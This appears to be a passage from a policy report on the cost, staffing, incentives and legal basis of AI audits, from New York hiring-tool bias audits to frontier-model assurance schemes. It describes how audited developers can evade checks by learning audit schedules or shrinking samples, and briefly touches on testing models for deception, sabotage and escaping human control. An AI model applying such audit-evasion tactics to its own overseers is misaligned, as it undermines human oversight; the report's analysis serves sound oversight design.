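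Developers can game the timing of audits as well. *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulated a company that reports a figure in each of 12 rounds and can overstate it by 5 percentage points, while an auditor checks four of the rounds. When the company knew the schedule, it overstated the figure only in unchecked rounds and was never caught. When the auditor chose the rounds at random and kept them secret, the company was caught in all 30 simulations, whether it overstated every time or tried to guess the schedule. Both schedules used four checks, so secrecy added no cost for the auditor. However, the simulated companies followed fixed rules, and a real company might find a better strategy.

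Surprise doesn't help if the company controls the evidence. In another simulation, the company based its report on 100 cases instead of 1,000. This widened the auditor's margin of error from about 3 points to 10, so the same 5-point overstatement passed every check. Requiring at least 500 cases caught it at the first audit, but the rule would also flag an honest company that had few cases to report. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (2026) raises a similar concern that online platforms could use a published audit protocol to choose how their harmful content is measured, without removing any of it.

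## What audits sell for, and how many auditors there are

Published prices for AI audits range from about $2,000 for a statistical check on one hiring tool to several million dollars a year for continuous oversight of a leading AI company. The low figures come from a seller's website and the high ones from a loose estimate, so a regulator should treat both as rough.

### Prices from narrow to broad

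The cheapest audits are the bias audits that New York City's Local Law 144 requires for automated hiring tools. Langley (2026), in *How much does a NYC bias audit cost?*, says independent auditors charge about $1,500 to $2,000 per tool. Langley's own firm, Bias Audit USA, lists $1,950. Larger firms commonly charge low-to-mid five figures for complex jobs or several tools, but most publish no price. Langley sells these audits and has an interest in making rivals look expensive, so the firm's own list price is the most reliable of these figures.

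Audits of AI companies are at the other end of the market. Brundage and colleagues grade them by AI Assurance Level (AAL), which describes how much confidence an audit can justify. At AAL-1, auditors test one system over a few weeks or months and largely rely on the company's statements for the rest. At AAL-2, they spend months checking the company's statements against direct evidence. At AAL-3, they have access to everything for several years, and AAL-4 is meant to catch a company that is actively trying to deceive them.

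| Audit | Price | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| One hiring tool, New York | $1,500 to $2,000 | Langley's account of the market |
| Two or three hiring tools, New York | $3,950 | Bias Audit USA's list price |
| Complex hiring audit by a large firm | Low-to-mid five figures | Langley's account of competitors |
| AAL-1 | $300,000 to $600,000 | Estimate by Brundage and colleagues |
| AAL-2 | $1 million or more | The same estimate |
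| AAL-3 or AAL-4 | Several million dollars a year | The same estimate |

Brundage and colleagues attach "very high uncertainty" to their January 2026 figures. At the time, they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, so the bottom row can't be based on prices charged for past audits.

Staffing costs in this field offer a check on the AAL-1 estimate. Brundage runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that designs standards for audits. Fortune (2026) reported in January that AVERI wanted $13 million to cover 14 staff and two years of operations, or about $464,000 per person per year including overheads. At that rate, an AAL-1 fee would pay for a team of four for two to four months, which fits the description of the audit but leaves no money for computing.

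The cost of computing and test materials could easily exceed such a budget. The $400,000 of credits that METR used in its Hugging Face inquiry would have taken most of a mid-range AAL-1 fee. Good tests of hacking skill are also expensive. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), the head of the evaluation company EquiStamp describes a request for a harder test built on serious, unpublished software flaws. Each flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, partly because governments bid for them, so a test with ten would cost $500,000 to $1 million before anybody ran it.

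Prices in one audit market may be a poor guide to prices in another, because different firms can serve each market. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to undergo regular audits, which management consulting firms sell. Those firms weren't doing any of New York's hiring audits when researchers studied that market in 2023.

### What New York's law asks for

New York City's Local Law 144 created the best-studied market for AI audits. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), employers may not use an automated hiring tool in the city unless an independent auditor has audited it for bias and the employer has given the required notices. The employer must have the audit repeated every year and post a summary on its website.

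The audit itself is a short calculation. For a tool that selects applicants, the auditor works out each group's selection rate and then

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80, which just meets the four-fifths rule. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group scoring above the median. The law covers two sexes, seven racial and ethnic groups, and their combinations, so there are at most 2 + 7 + 14 = 23 ratios.

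The law sets no minimum ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool.

### Few employers buy the audits

In *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 of them and notices from 13. The others didn't necessarily break the law, because it applies only to tools that "substantially assist" or replace human judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools do, so two employers using the same software could reach opposite conclusions.

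Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits by 11 auditors. Three firms produced more than half of the reports. The city keeps no public collection, so six researchers spent hundreds of hours searching for and processing the audits. This labor is also a cost of the system, but it falls on readers instead of the employer or the auditor.

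These numbers suggest a tiny market. If the 44 reports had sold for $4,000 each, the 11 auditors would have shared $176,000 over 16 months. Even at $30,000 each, the total would be $1.3 million, or about $120,000 per auditor. (Audits that employers bought but never posted would add to this.)

Fines give employers a strong reason to buy an audit if the law is enforced. They run from $500 to $1,500 a day, and a year at the lowest rate comes to $182,500. An employer that put the chance of such a fine above about 1% would expect to save money by buying a $1,950 audit. But Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they wrote. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, reports that the state comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025 and called it "ineffective". An audit that reveals bias also exposes the employer to bad publicity and possible lawsuits, which can make even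 a cheap audit look like a bad deal.

### What the published audits contain

In 53% of the audits, Gerchick and colleagues found at least one impact ratio below 0.8, which may indicate a problem. If each audit had cost $1,950, finding one with such a ratio would have cost about $3,700 on average. Some of these low ratios will be due to chance, because an audit can report up to 23 ratios and some of the groups are small.

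Missing data is a more serious weakness. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown, and the law lets auditors leave those applicants out of the ratios if they state how many there were. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. Suppose a group has *a* known applicants, the tool selected *s* of them, and *x* further applicants have no recorded group. If all the unknown applicants belonged to this group, its selection rate would be somewhere in the range

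s / (a + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (a + x)

In the earlier example, suppose another 20 applicants didn't give their sex. If all 20 were women, the women's selection rate would be between 40/120 and 60/120, or 33% and 50%. The reported ratio of 0.80 could be anything from 0.67 to 1.00. Across the published audits, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 if the unknown applicants all belonged to a single group. That is close to a worst case, since they are unlikely to do so. When the researchers instead assumed these applicants had the same mix of groups as the known applicants, the share fell to 28%.

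Auditors may also use invented "test data" if the employer has too little real data, as they did in 16% of the reports. In one audit, they produced applicants' scores with a random number generator. Such an audit costs almost nothing, but it provides no information about how the tool treats people.

The impact ratio is a simple metric, but auditors disagreed about which groups to include when choosing its denominator. As a result, 54% of the audits contained at least one ratio above 1, which is impossible under the law's definition because the most selected group is the denominator.

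### What the auditors said

*Auditing Work* (2024) draws on interviews with 16 people working under the law. They said the calculation was easy but the data was hard to get. The law puts the duty on the employer, but the tool's vendor often holds the data and may refuse to share it. One auditor had to be "kind of aggressive" with a vendor. One client had no data on gender and assumed an even split because the national population is about half female. Some auditors guessed applicants' race from their names, which the city's rules forbid.

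Interviewees also disagreed about what counts as an auditor. Some sold advice on fixing problems along with the audit, while others thought that advising a client made them unfit to audit it. A few employers had used one of their own departments as the "independent" auditor. Two interviewees said wider consulting on responsible AI paid better than helping companies through the audits, which makes sense if the audit market is as small as published reports suggest.

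### Why the audits are cheap

The narrow metric is probably the main reason. The auditor needs one table of results from existing data, and doesn't have to query a model, access its internals or judge whether a ratio is acceptable. Software can do most of this. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) describes a tool that the authors' company, Eticas, built to automate the required tests.

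The law lets employers pool their data, so one analysis can serve several clients, which probably lowers the price further. Gerchick and colleagues found identical results in reports that different employers had posted about what seemed to be the same tools. But readers often can't tell how much of the data came from the employer named on the report.

Missing data keeps the price of audits down only because an audit can satisfy the law without it. Otherwise it should make audits more expensive, because auditors would have to spend time chasing it. An auditor who spent 30 hours persuading a vendor to hand over better records would charge more and produce a more accurate report, but the client would be no more compliant.

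A price of $2,000 is therefore a poor basis for estimating the cost of a thorough bias audit. An auditor who also had to fill gaps in the data, test the tool at the employer's own cut-off score and check for bias by disability or age would do much more work.

### How many auditors there are

There are few auditors for advanced AI. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that the specialised nonprofits and government institutes had a few hundred full-time staff between them. METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had 15 to 20. The UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff, and its American counterpart had far fewer. Brundage and colleagues thought the field could probably cover most leading developers at the lower assurance levels, but not all of them at the highest.

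Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, estimated how many people a government would need to audit AI. They compared nine auditing systems in other industries, including aviation, medical software and cybersecurity at nuclear plants. For the American public bodies, they scaled the number of staff to the size of the US generative AI industry, then about $25 billion. They concluded that a large jurisdiction would need hundreds of staff if AI proved as risky and as concentrated in a few companies as the most tightly supervised of those industries. Investigating a single threat might take up to a dozen people.

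Stein and colleagues call this a rough first estimate, and scaling by revenue is its weakest part. If AI companies' revenue quadrupled, the method would estimate a need for four times as many auditors, even if the number of companies to audit stayed the same. The estimate for a single threat is more useful because it describes the auditing work.

They also expect public bodies to need grey-box or white-box access to test for critical risks themselves. Private firms, under public supervision, could handle standard black-box tests and audits of governance and security. The mix of skills also matters. At the US Food and Drug Administration, which assesses complex products directly, more than 70% of the auditing staff are technical specialists.

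Demand is growing faster than the workforce. California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) describes a Massachusetts bill that would require an evaluation of catastrophic risks about every four months and a compliance audit every year. If each evaluation covered four threats, with a dozen people working full time on each threat, one developer would need 48 people all year. Six developers would need 288, about as many as the whole field had in January.

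Auditors are hard to recruit because few people have the skills. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician, says he has audited around 30 AI companies. He argues in Krywko (2026), *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that an audit team needs an expert to match every role on the development team. If the developer has a specialist in some part of training and the audit team doesn't, the team can't audit that part.

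An August opinion piece in Fortune (2026) argues that the main shortage is of demand for audits, and that if the law required independent checks, auditing would become a profession and engineers would join it. This is plausible over several years, since few people train for jobs that don't exist. That would be less help to a regulator whose rules start next year, and Irwin reports that training auditors may take longer than many people realise. In the meantime, more buyers competing for the same few hundred people would push prices up, so the AAL estimates may be too low.

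The shortage can also make audits shorter instead of more expensive. In July 2026, some testers told Axios that they were getting days to study a new model instead of the weeks they used to get. They often shared one rate-limited connection with other testers and quickly reached its limit. If an audit's price falls by half, a regulator should check whether the auditor has become more efficient or just had less time.

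### How the payer shapes the method

Every extra hour of work reduces the profit of an auditor on a fixed fee. If the fee is $2,000 and staff cost $100 an hour, the auditor breaks even at 20 hours, and spending ten more hours investigating an odd result would lose $1,000. Fixed fees therefore favour automated tests that take a predictable amount of time. Paying by the hour removes that pressure but gives the auditor a reason to work slowly.

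The audited company's fee can also affect what the auditor is willing to report. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, says evaluators should accept no payment that depends on their findings and do no other significant business with the company. A flat fee meets the condition on payment, but an auditor who hopes for next year's contract still has a reason to please the client. In New York, Gerchick and colleagues found 13 reports from 2023 that had a successor in 2024, and in almost every case the same auditor produced both. Employers may have kept the same auditor simply to avoid explaining their systems to a new one.

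Donated credits encourage an auditor to use computing in place of people. If tokens are free and researchers' time isn't, the auditor has reason to have AI agents do most of the reading, as METR did in the Hugging Face inquiry. An auditor given the same value in cash might hire more readers and run fewer searches.

AI companies can influence evaluators by granting or withholding access, even when they don't pay them. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators have to stay on the companies' "good side". This gives evaluators an incentive to prefer methods that a company will readily accept, such as black-box tests on a finished model, over ones that need its training records.

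Philanthropy lets evaluators choose their own questions, but donors have views too. AVERI had raised $7.5 million of its $13 million by January 2026, from funders that included charitable foundations, the AI Underwriting Company, and current and former employees of AI companies. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Such ties can make an evaluator's findings less persuasive to people who distrust the movement, though they don't show that the findings are wrong.

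Public funding suits methods with high fixed costs, because a government institute can use the same tools to audit every developer. Stein and colleagues also rate public bodies as the most independent type of auditor. But public bodies are inflexible, which matters when a developer gives a week's notice of a new model.

### Competition on price

Low-price competition becomes a problem when the buyer doesn't benefit from a better audit. Suppose a careful bias audit costs $10,000, a quick one costs $2,000, and either satisfies the law. An employer that only needs an audit to post will choose the quick one, and the careful auditor will have to cut hours or leave the market. A developer that wants to find flaws in its own system may pay more for an audit that detects more of them.

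Financial auditing gives some support to this worry. Brundage and colleagues say that audits turned into "rubber stamping" before the 2008 financial crisis, when auditors were competing for contracts from the companies they audited. Stein and colleagues conclude from earlier research that when clients choose their auditors, the auditors tend to be lenient so that they will be chosen again. A possible example comes from New York, where one auditor declared whether tools had "passed" even when most applicants' demographic data was missing. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. This is weak evidence, because an employer whose tool failed might not publish the report.

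Accreditation is the most common reply. New York has no pool of accredited auditors, so any organisation without a financial stake can do the work. Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation programme and a body that supervises auditors, modelled on the board that oversees auditors of American public companies. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, also asks who audits the auditors, though her firm sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from a rule requiring it.

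Accreditation would raise the price of small audits by a larger percentage than the price of large ones. If it cost an auditor $50,000 a year, a firm doing 25 small bias audits a year would have to add $2,000 to each, doubling the price. A firm doing two $1 million audits a year would add $25,000 to each, or 2.5%. Cheap, narrow audits may therefore need a lighter accreditation scheme, or only a few large firms will sell them.

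Accreditation also can't ensure that a qualified auditor spends enough time on the job. American financial auditing relies on further rules, including the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which bars auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Those companies still hire and pay the private firms that audit them. A similar ban for AI auditors would remove a conflict of interest, but it might raise prices. If auditors sell cheap audits partly to win more profitable consulting work, they would have to charge more under a ban.

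Clients could also be required to rotate auditors regularly, so that no auditor has a long relationship to protect. The main cost is that each new auditor has to learn the developer's systems. Suppose this costs $200,000 and the audit itself costs $800,000 a year. An auditor who stays for five years costs an average of $840,000 a year, while a new one every year costs $1 million, or 19% more. Rotation is also hard in a field with so few organisations, particularly when each specialises in a different risk. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter suggests instead having several evaluators in the company at once and letting them say publicly where they disagree.

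The most direct response is to stop companies from choosing and paying their own auditors. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors, collect fees from developers and assign an auditor to each audit. Auditors could then no longer win business by being lenient or cheap. But the fee scheme would be opt-in, so a developer that expects a bad result could stay out.

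Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers could pay for audits, since they would lose money if an audit missed a serious risk and so have a reason to want accurate ones. They also mention an industry levy and payments from businesses that use AI in high-stakes work. For AAL-3, they would require someone other than the audited company to pay, but they don't recommend a particular funding model because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work.

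A pool still puts pressure on quality if its fees are too low. An assigned auditor who receives $2,000 for an audit that costs $10,000 to do carefully has the same reason to do a less careful job as one who won the contract by bidding $2,000. To set a fair fee, the clearinghouse would need to know how many hours and tokens a careful audit takes, and auditors rarely publish either.

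## How cost comparisons could change what regulators and auditors adopt

A cost comparison can change how auditors work only if someone who chooses audit methods sees it. Depending on the scheme, that could be the auditor, a government official or the company under audit. None of the main schemes for auditing advanced AI is known to cap the cost of an audit, and most do not prescribe a method.

### What current laws and agreements fix

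The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) is the first American state law that requires leading AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year. The requirement begins in 2028 and applies to developers that build the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. The auditor checks whether the developer has published a plan for managing catastrophic risks and followed it.

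California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws regulating AI auditors on 9 September 2026. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent organisations to verify AI systems, and AB 1405 requires a state register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. After that date, unregistered auditors may not assess the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law.

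The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is a bill that would create a national scheme for auditing AI developers. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that it went to two House committees on 23 July 2026. A developer that has spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and earned more than $50 million would need a yearly compliance audit much like the one in Illinois. A developer with more than $10 billion in spending and $5 billion in revenue would also have to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether its safeguards are good enough, with a report at least every six months. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the bill would override state rules on such audits, including Illinois's.

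Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 describes one way to comply. Developers who sign it agree to use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is at least as safe as a comparable one or they cannot find a qualified evaluator after searching.

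The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is also voluntary. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the accord's six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December. They have set no date for the auditors to finish.

| Scheme | Method | Access | Payer | Cost limit |
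|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | "Generally accepted" standards, which the law doesn't name | Materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit | Developer may pay, but not according to the result | None |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Working groups will write standards | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| FRONTIER Act: compliance audit | "Generally accepted" methods, which the bill doesn't name | Materials, records, staff and systems | Developer may pay, but not according to the result | None |
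| FRONTIER Act: licensed verifier | Verifier's own plan, subject to an official's approval | The same, without redactions | Developer hires the verifier | None |
| EU AI Act and code | State of the art, with details in the code | "Adequate" access, including internals where appropriate | Developer | None |
| White House accord | None announced | None announced | Companies hire the auditors | None announced |

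The EU code comes closest to regulating cost, but it sets a minimum. Under the code, developers should allow 20 business days for most evaluations and give evaluators enough computing power for long, parallel and repeated runs. Developers and evaluators could still disagree about how much computing power is enough.

Small differences in legal wording could affect which methods auditors can use. Illinois guarantees access to "materials", which a developer might interpret as only documents. The federal bill adds staff and systems, so an auditor would have a stronger claim to test the model directly. Both let the developer ban copying and require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises. A copying ban could prevent the auditor from giving the documents to an AI model on its own computers, and the auditor might then need 100 hours for work that the model could do in one.

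The phrase "generally accepted" gives auditors little guidance, because the field has few accepted methods. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article by the campaign group Transparency Coalition, identifies only one generally recognised framework for managing AI risk, a voluntary one from the US standards agency. In Illinois, the method is therefore mostly up to the auditor, whom the developer chooses. In California, state working groups will write the standards, so they could use cost comparisons directly.

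### Where an official could use the figures

The licensing scheme in the federal bill is the best opportunity to use cost comparisons. An applicant for a licence would have to submit the tests, measurements and methods it planned to use. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new post, could approve the applicant only after finding every part of the plan adequate. With good data, an official could tell if one plan would catch half as many flaws as another for the same money.

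The bill also discourages verifiers from choosing a method just because it is cheap. The official would have to revoke a verifier's licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had reported the problem and recommended adequate fixes. Suppose a licence is worth $10 million in future profits. A method that saves $100,000 is then worth using only if it raises the chance of losing the licence by less than 1 percentage point.

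The official could order a second assessment to check the first. This would cost more, but it would show how much two audits of the same system overlap in the problems they find.

However, the bill wouldn't require anyone to publish the hours and computing that audits use, or their prices. It would require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on the number of verifiers, their capacity and the barriers to entering the market. Adding the missing figures to that report would be a small change.

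The accord gives an outside official much less to work with. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as telling the companies to "police yourselves". Desai points out that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an assessor or what independence requires, so two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. The companies are also due to hire auditors a month before they must set minimum standards for their safety controls, so the first auditors may begin without settled standards to audit against.

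### A few deep audits or many shallow ones

Two developers have already invited outside evaluators to work inside their companies. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff access close to that of its own employees, and compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions, according to *An update on independent evaluators*. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

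OpenAI followed in November with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI reserves the right to redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Neither company has published what this costs. AVERI budgeted $464,000 per person per year. At that rate, a team of six would cost about $2.8 million a year, roughly as much as six mid-priced audits at AAL-1, the lightest grade. The embedded team has to learn the developer's systems only once, and it can ask follow-up questions immediately. In the Hugging Face inquiry, by contrast, METR waited 12 days for a wider set of data.

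Six separate auditors may still find more. Suppose the embedded team would find 80% of a company's serious flaws, while each outside auditor would find 30%. If the six outside auditors miss flaws independently, together they find

1 − 0.7⁶ = 88%

But suppose half of the flaws are invisible without inside access, and each auditor has a 60% chance of finding any of the others. Each auditor still finds 30% of all flaws, but the six together find only

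0.5 × (1 − 0.4⁶) = 50%

These figures are invented, but they show that before choosing, a regulator needs to know how many serious flaws an auditor can see from outside.

The supply of auditors also limits how many deep audits are possible. Placing six people at each of the accord's six companies would take 36 auditors, and METR had only about 21 to 50 staff in January. Using several organisations, as OpenAI does, spreads the work and reduces the chance that every auditor misses the same problems. A developer with one embedded team could also buy a few cheap outside tests each year and use any flaws they reveal to check what the team is missing.

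Embedded teams may also become too friendly with their hosts. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence and method as possible, so that outside scientists can judge the evaluators too. Cotra, who works at METR, admits that its Hugging Face report fell short because METR published neither its prompts nor its code. Fuller publication would also reduce later auditors' set-up costs, because they could reuse the methods.

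### Likely shifts, by audit question

No regulator is known to have chosen an audit method based on a published cost comparison. The changes described below are therefore inferences, mostly from small experiments.

Fairness auditors would probably buy more queries before asking for more access. In Goyal and colleagues' experiment, extra queries reduced the error much more than access to the model's internals did, though the evidence comes from very small models. If each query cost one cent, detecting a 5-point gap between two groups would take roughly 3,140 queries and cost $31. When the true gap exceeds the legal limit by only 1 point, an audit would need 78,000 queries, which would cost $780, less than half the list price of a New York bias audit. Writing realistic applications would probably cost more than sending them.

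In New York, this shift would require a change in the law, because auditors can comply with the current law by calculating ratios from existing records.

Access matters more for detecting whether a developer has passed off a false answer as the model's own. Goyal and colleagues' detectors never beat guessing when they had only the model's answers, so a regulator would have good reason to stop paying for more queries of the same kind. But even full access gave an AUROC of only about 0.69, which is too low to support an accusation. The money may be better spent on preventing manipulation, for example by having the auditor run the model directly. That would need access to the developer's systems, which the federal bill provides for explicitly and the Illinois law doesn't.

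Incident inquiries would probably need large token budgets agreed in advance. The evidence is a single case, METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, which used about $400,000 in credits. A regulator could still prepare for the next incident by arranging credits, a high rate limit and enough people to check the output. The federal bill would let the Under Secretary order an extra assessment after a serious incident but sets no budget for it.

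For broad screening, the evidence favours automated sweeps followed by human checks. In the sabotage study, the best AI auditors did at least as well as people who had older AI tools. Checking the results can cost far more than the sweep, so with better cost data, auditors might hire more checkers instead of running more tests. The main weakness of sweeps is that they can miss well-hidden flaws. On the AuditBench models that were hardest to audit, none of the tools improved the agent's success rate by more than about 2 percentage points.

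Some auditors are already combining the two kinds of work. Desai describes a new service from the American accountants' professional body and an AI certification company. It pairs an ordinary examination of a company's security controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. This shows that firms expect to sell the combination, but not that it finds more flaws for the money.

Illinois' compliance audits check whether a company followed its own safety plan. This mostly means reading records and interviewing staff, so the main cost will be labor. An auditor might use AI to sort the records first and spend the time saved on interviews, but there is little direct evidence on how well this would work with AI developers' records.

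A cost comparison would be premature for some questions, because nobody can calculate a method's cost per detection without knowing its detection rate. Cotra, for example, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether advanced AI systems might try to escape human control, and that developers' claims about this are too vague to verify. Cotra would therefore have outside investigators put more effort into producing new evidence and less into verifying companies' claims. A regulator could judge such an investigation by whether it changed what experts believe or gave later auditors a method they could use.

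### Two precedents

Complaints about cost have changed an audit standard before. After the Enron and WorldCom frauds, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required American public companies to have an auditor check their internal controls, the procedures meant to keep their accounts accurate. In 2004, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises those auditors, set out how to do this check in Auditing Standard 2.

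Financial Executives International surveyed 217 companies in early 2005. They put the average first-year cost of the checks at $4.36 million, 39% more than companies had predicted the previous summer. This figure included the companies' own work as well as the auditors' fees, so it was closer to a full cost than most published figures for AI audits are.

In 2007, the board replaced the rules with Auditing Standard 5. Auditors now had to begin with the risks most likely to cause a serious error in the accounts, and to concentrate on the controls that address those risks. They no longer had to give a separate opinion on the company's own assessment of its controls, and they could rely more on other people's work. In a 2009 study, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, found that the average cost to companies subject to the audit had fallen about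 19%, from $2.87 million to $2.33 million.

This supports the claim that cost data can change audit methods within about three years. It is weaker evidence that the change was an improvement, because companies could add up what they had spent but nobody could count the frauds that the audits had prevented. When the board's inspectors reviewed 309 audits by large firms in 2010, they found that in 46 of them (15%) the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion on internal controls. Inspectors tend to choose riskier audits, and auditors had problems under the old standard too, so this doesn't show that the cheaper standard caused the problem.

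Congress permanently exempted the smallest companies from the auditor's check in 2010 because of its cost. Regulators had already repeatedly postponed the check for these companies, whose publicly traded shares were worth less than $75 million.

In health technology assessment, a public body weighs a treatment's costs against its effects before a health system decides whether to pay for it. The best-known example is NICE, which advises the National Health Service in England. For many years, NICE generally set the limit at £20,000 to £30,000 for each extra year of healthy life. *The Influence of Cost-Effectiveness and Other Factors on NICE Decisions* (Dakin et al., 2015) examined its decisions up to 2011 and found that cost-effectiveness alone correctly predicted 82% of them. NICE also approved some treatments above the limit, and a treatment costing about £40,000 per extra year of healthy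 life had roughly an even chance of rejection.

NICE's figures matter because the health service normally has to fund a treatment within three months of a positive recommendation. The same studies can't have as direct an effect in America, because a 2010 law bars Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, from using this kind of cost threshold to decide what it covers.

NICE also compares treatments on a common scale, which AI auditors don't have. For very rare diseases, where its usual cost limit would exclude nearly every treatment, NICE has a separate route with a limit that starts at £100,000.

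The two cases suggest that better cost data would change AI audits mainly where the person who can choose the method has a reason to care about the results. The official who would license verifiers under the federal bill could be in that position. An employer buying a New York bias audit usually isn't, and publishing more prices might only help employers find the cheapest auditor sooner.

### The case against comparing costs

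Critics could argue that cost comparisons favour methods whose benefits are easy to count. An automated sweep that finds 200 minor jailbreaks gives a regulator an impressive number for its annual report. An embedded auditor who spends the same money might find that engineers routinely skip an approval step before giving AI agents access to important systems. That counts as one finding, and its value is hard to estimate even if it matters more than all the jailbreaks.

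Test models with planted flaws add to this bias. Researchers can plant a secret preference in a model much more easily than a bad safety culture in a company, so methods that examine companies may have no published detection rates, while methods that examine models will have them. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know, so a precise cost per finding could hide that the test measured the wrong thing.

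Another objection is that rare disasters are almost impossible to price. Both the Illinois law and the federal bill define a catastrophic risk partly by damage of more than $1 billion from a single incident. Suppose a deeper audit costs an extra $1 million and raises the chance of catching a flaw that would cause exactly that much damage by 40 percentage points. It pays for itself if the chance that the system has such a flaw is at least

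$1 million / (0.40 × $1 billion) = 0.25%

The deeper audit saves $3 million on average if the true chance is 1%, but loses $960,000 if the chance is 0.01%. Nobody can currently distinguish these cases with much confidence, and $1 billion is only the minimum for a catastrophe. The calculation is still useful because it shows what a regulator would have to believe to reject the deeper audit.

Developers could also cite cost comparisons to refuse auditors access. The Illinois law and the federal bill guarantee access that is "reasonably necessary". If a published study found that black-box tests detect nearly as much as white-box tests at a tenth of the cost, a developer could argue that an auditor doesn't need the model's internals. Even if the study covered only fairness, or an easy set of planted flaws, the auditor would have to spend time and legal fees explaining why it didn't apply.

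Some complaints about cost are reasonable. According to Xinhua, the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, opposed the California laws because they would create a state-specific regime while national and international standards were still developing. If three states each required a separate $450,000 audit of the same safety plan, the developer would pay $1.35 million and the public might learn little more than it would from one audit. Illinois has partly addressed this duplication by letting developers comply through a federal scheme that its emergency management agency recognises as equivalent.

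Cost can also keep smaller companies out of the market. Desai warns that assurance may become too expensive for small developers and wants requirements to match the risk. This objection applies less to the Illinois law and the federal bill, whose audit requirements cover only large companies.

### Minimum assurance first, then cost

To avoid choosing a method only because it is the cheapest, a regulator could first set a minimum standard. Methods would have to detect a certain share of serious flaws without exceeding a limit on false alarms, and the regulator would compare costs only among those that passed. NICE does roughly the reverse by setting a maximum price for each unit of benefit.

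In the earlier choice between an automated sweep, a human red team and a white-box audit, neither the sweep nor the red team alone would meet a minimum detection rate of 75%. The table shows the options that might meet it.

| Option | Detection rate | Cost per audit |
|---|---|---|
| White-box audit, one-off | 0.80 | $200,000 |
| Sweep and red team together, if they miss flaws independently | 0.76 | $140,000 |
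| White-box audit, with set-up shared between ten audits | 0.80 | $65,000 |

For a single audit, the regulator should choose the sweep and the red team together. If their findings overlap enough to bring their combined rate down to 0.70, they fail, and the regulator should choose the white-box audit despite its price. For ten similar audits, the white-box method is the cheapest of the three anyway.

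Setting the minimum requires judgement. The regulator would need to keep some planted flaws secret so that developers couldn't train their models to pass. It would also need separate minimums for questions it can't put on the same scale, much as NICE treats very rare diseases separately. For example, it could require an audit of internal controls to include a minimum number of unannounced interviews, even though nobody can yet state the audit's detection rate.

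The federal bill already allows this approach, because it requires the Under Secretary to set minimum requirements for assessments. In Illinois, the legislature would have to add a minimum standard or wait for auditors to agree on one.

An auditor may reject a good method because it would have to pay for the tools itself, while rivals copied them for free. Public funding of fixed costs would address this problem. Suppose ten auditors each do one white-box audit, with a set-up cost of $150,000 per set of tools and $50,000 for each audit. If each auditor builds its own tools, they spend $2 million in total. If a public body builds one set and shares it, the total is $650,000, and small firms can compete without first raising $150,000.

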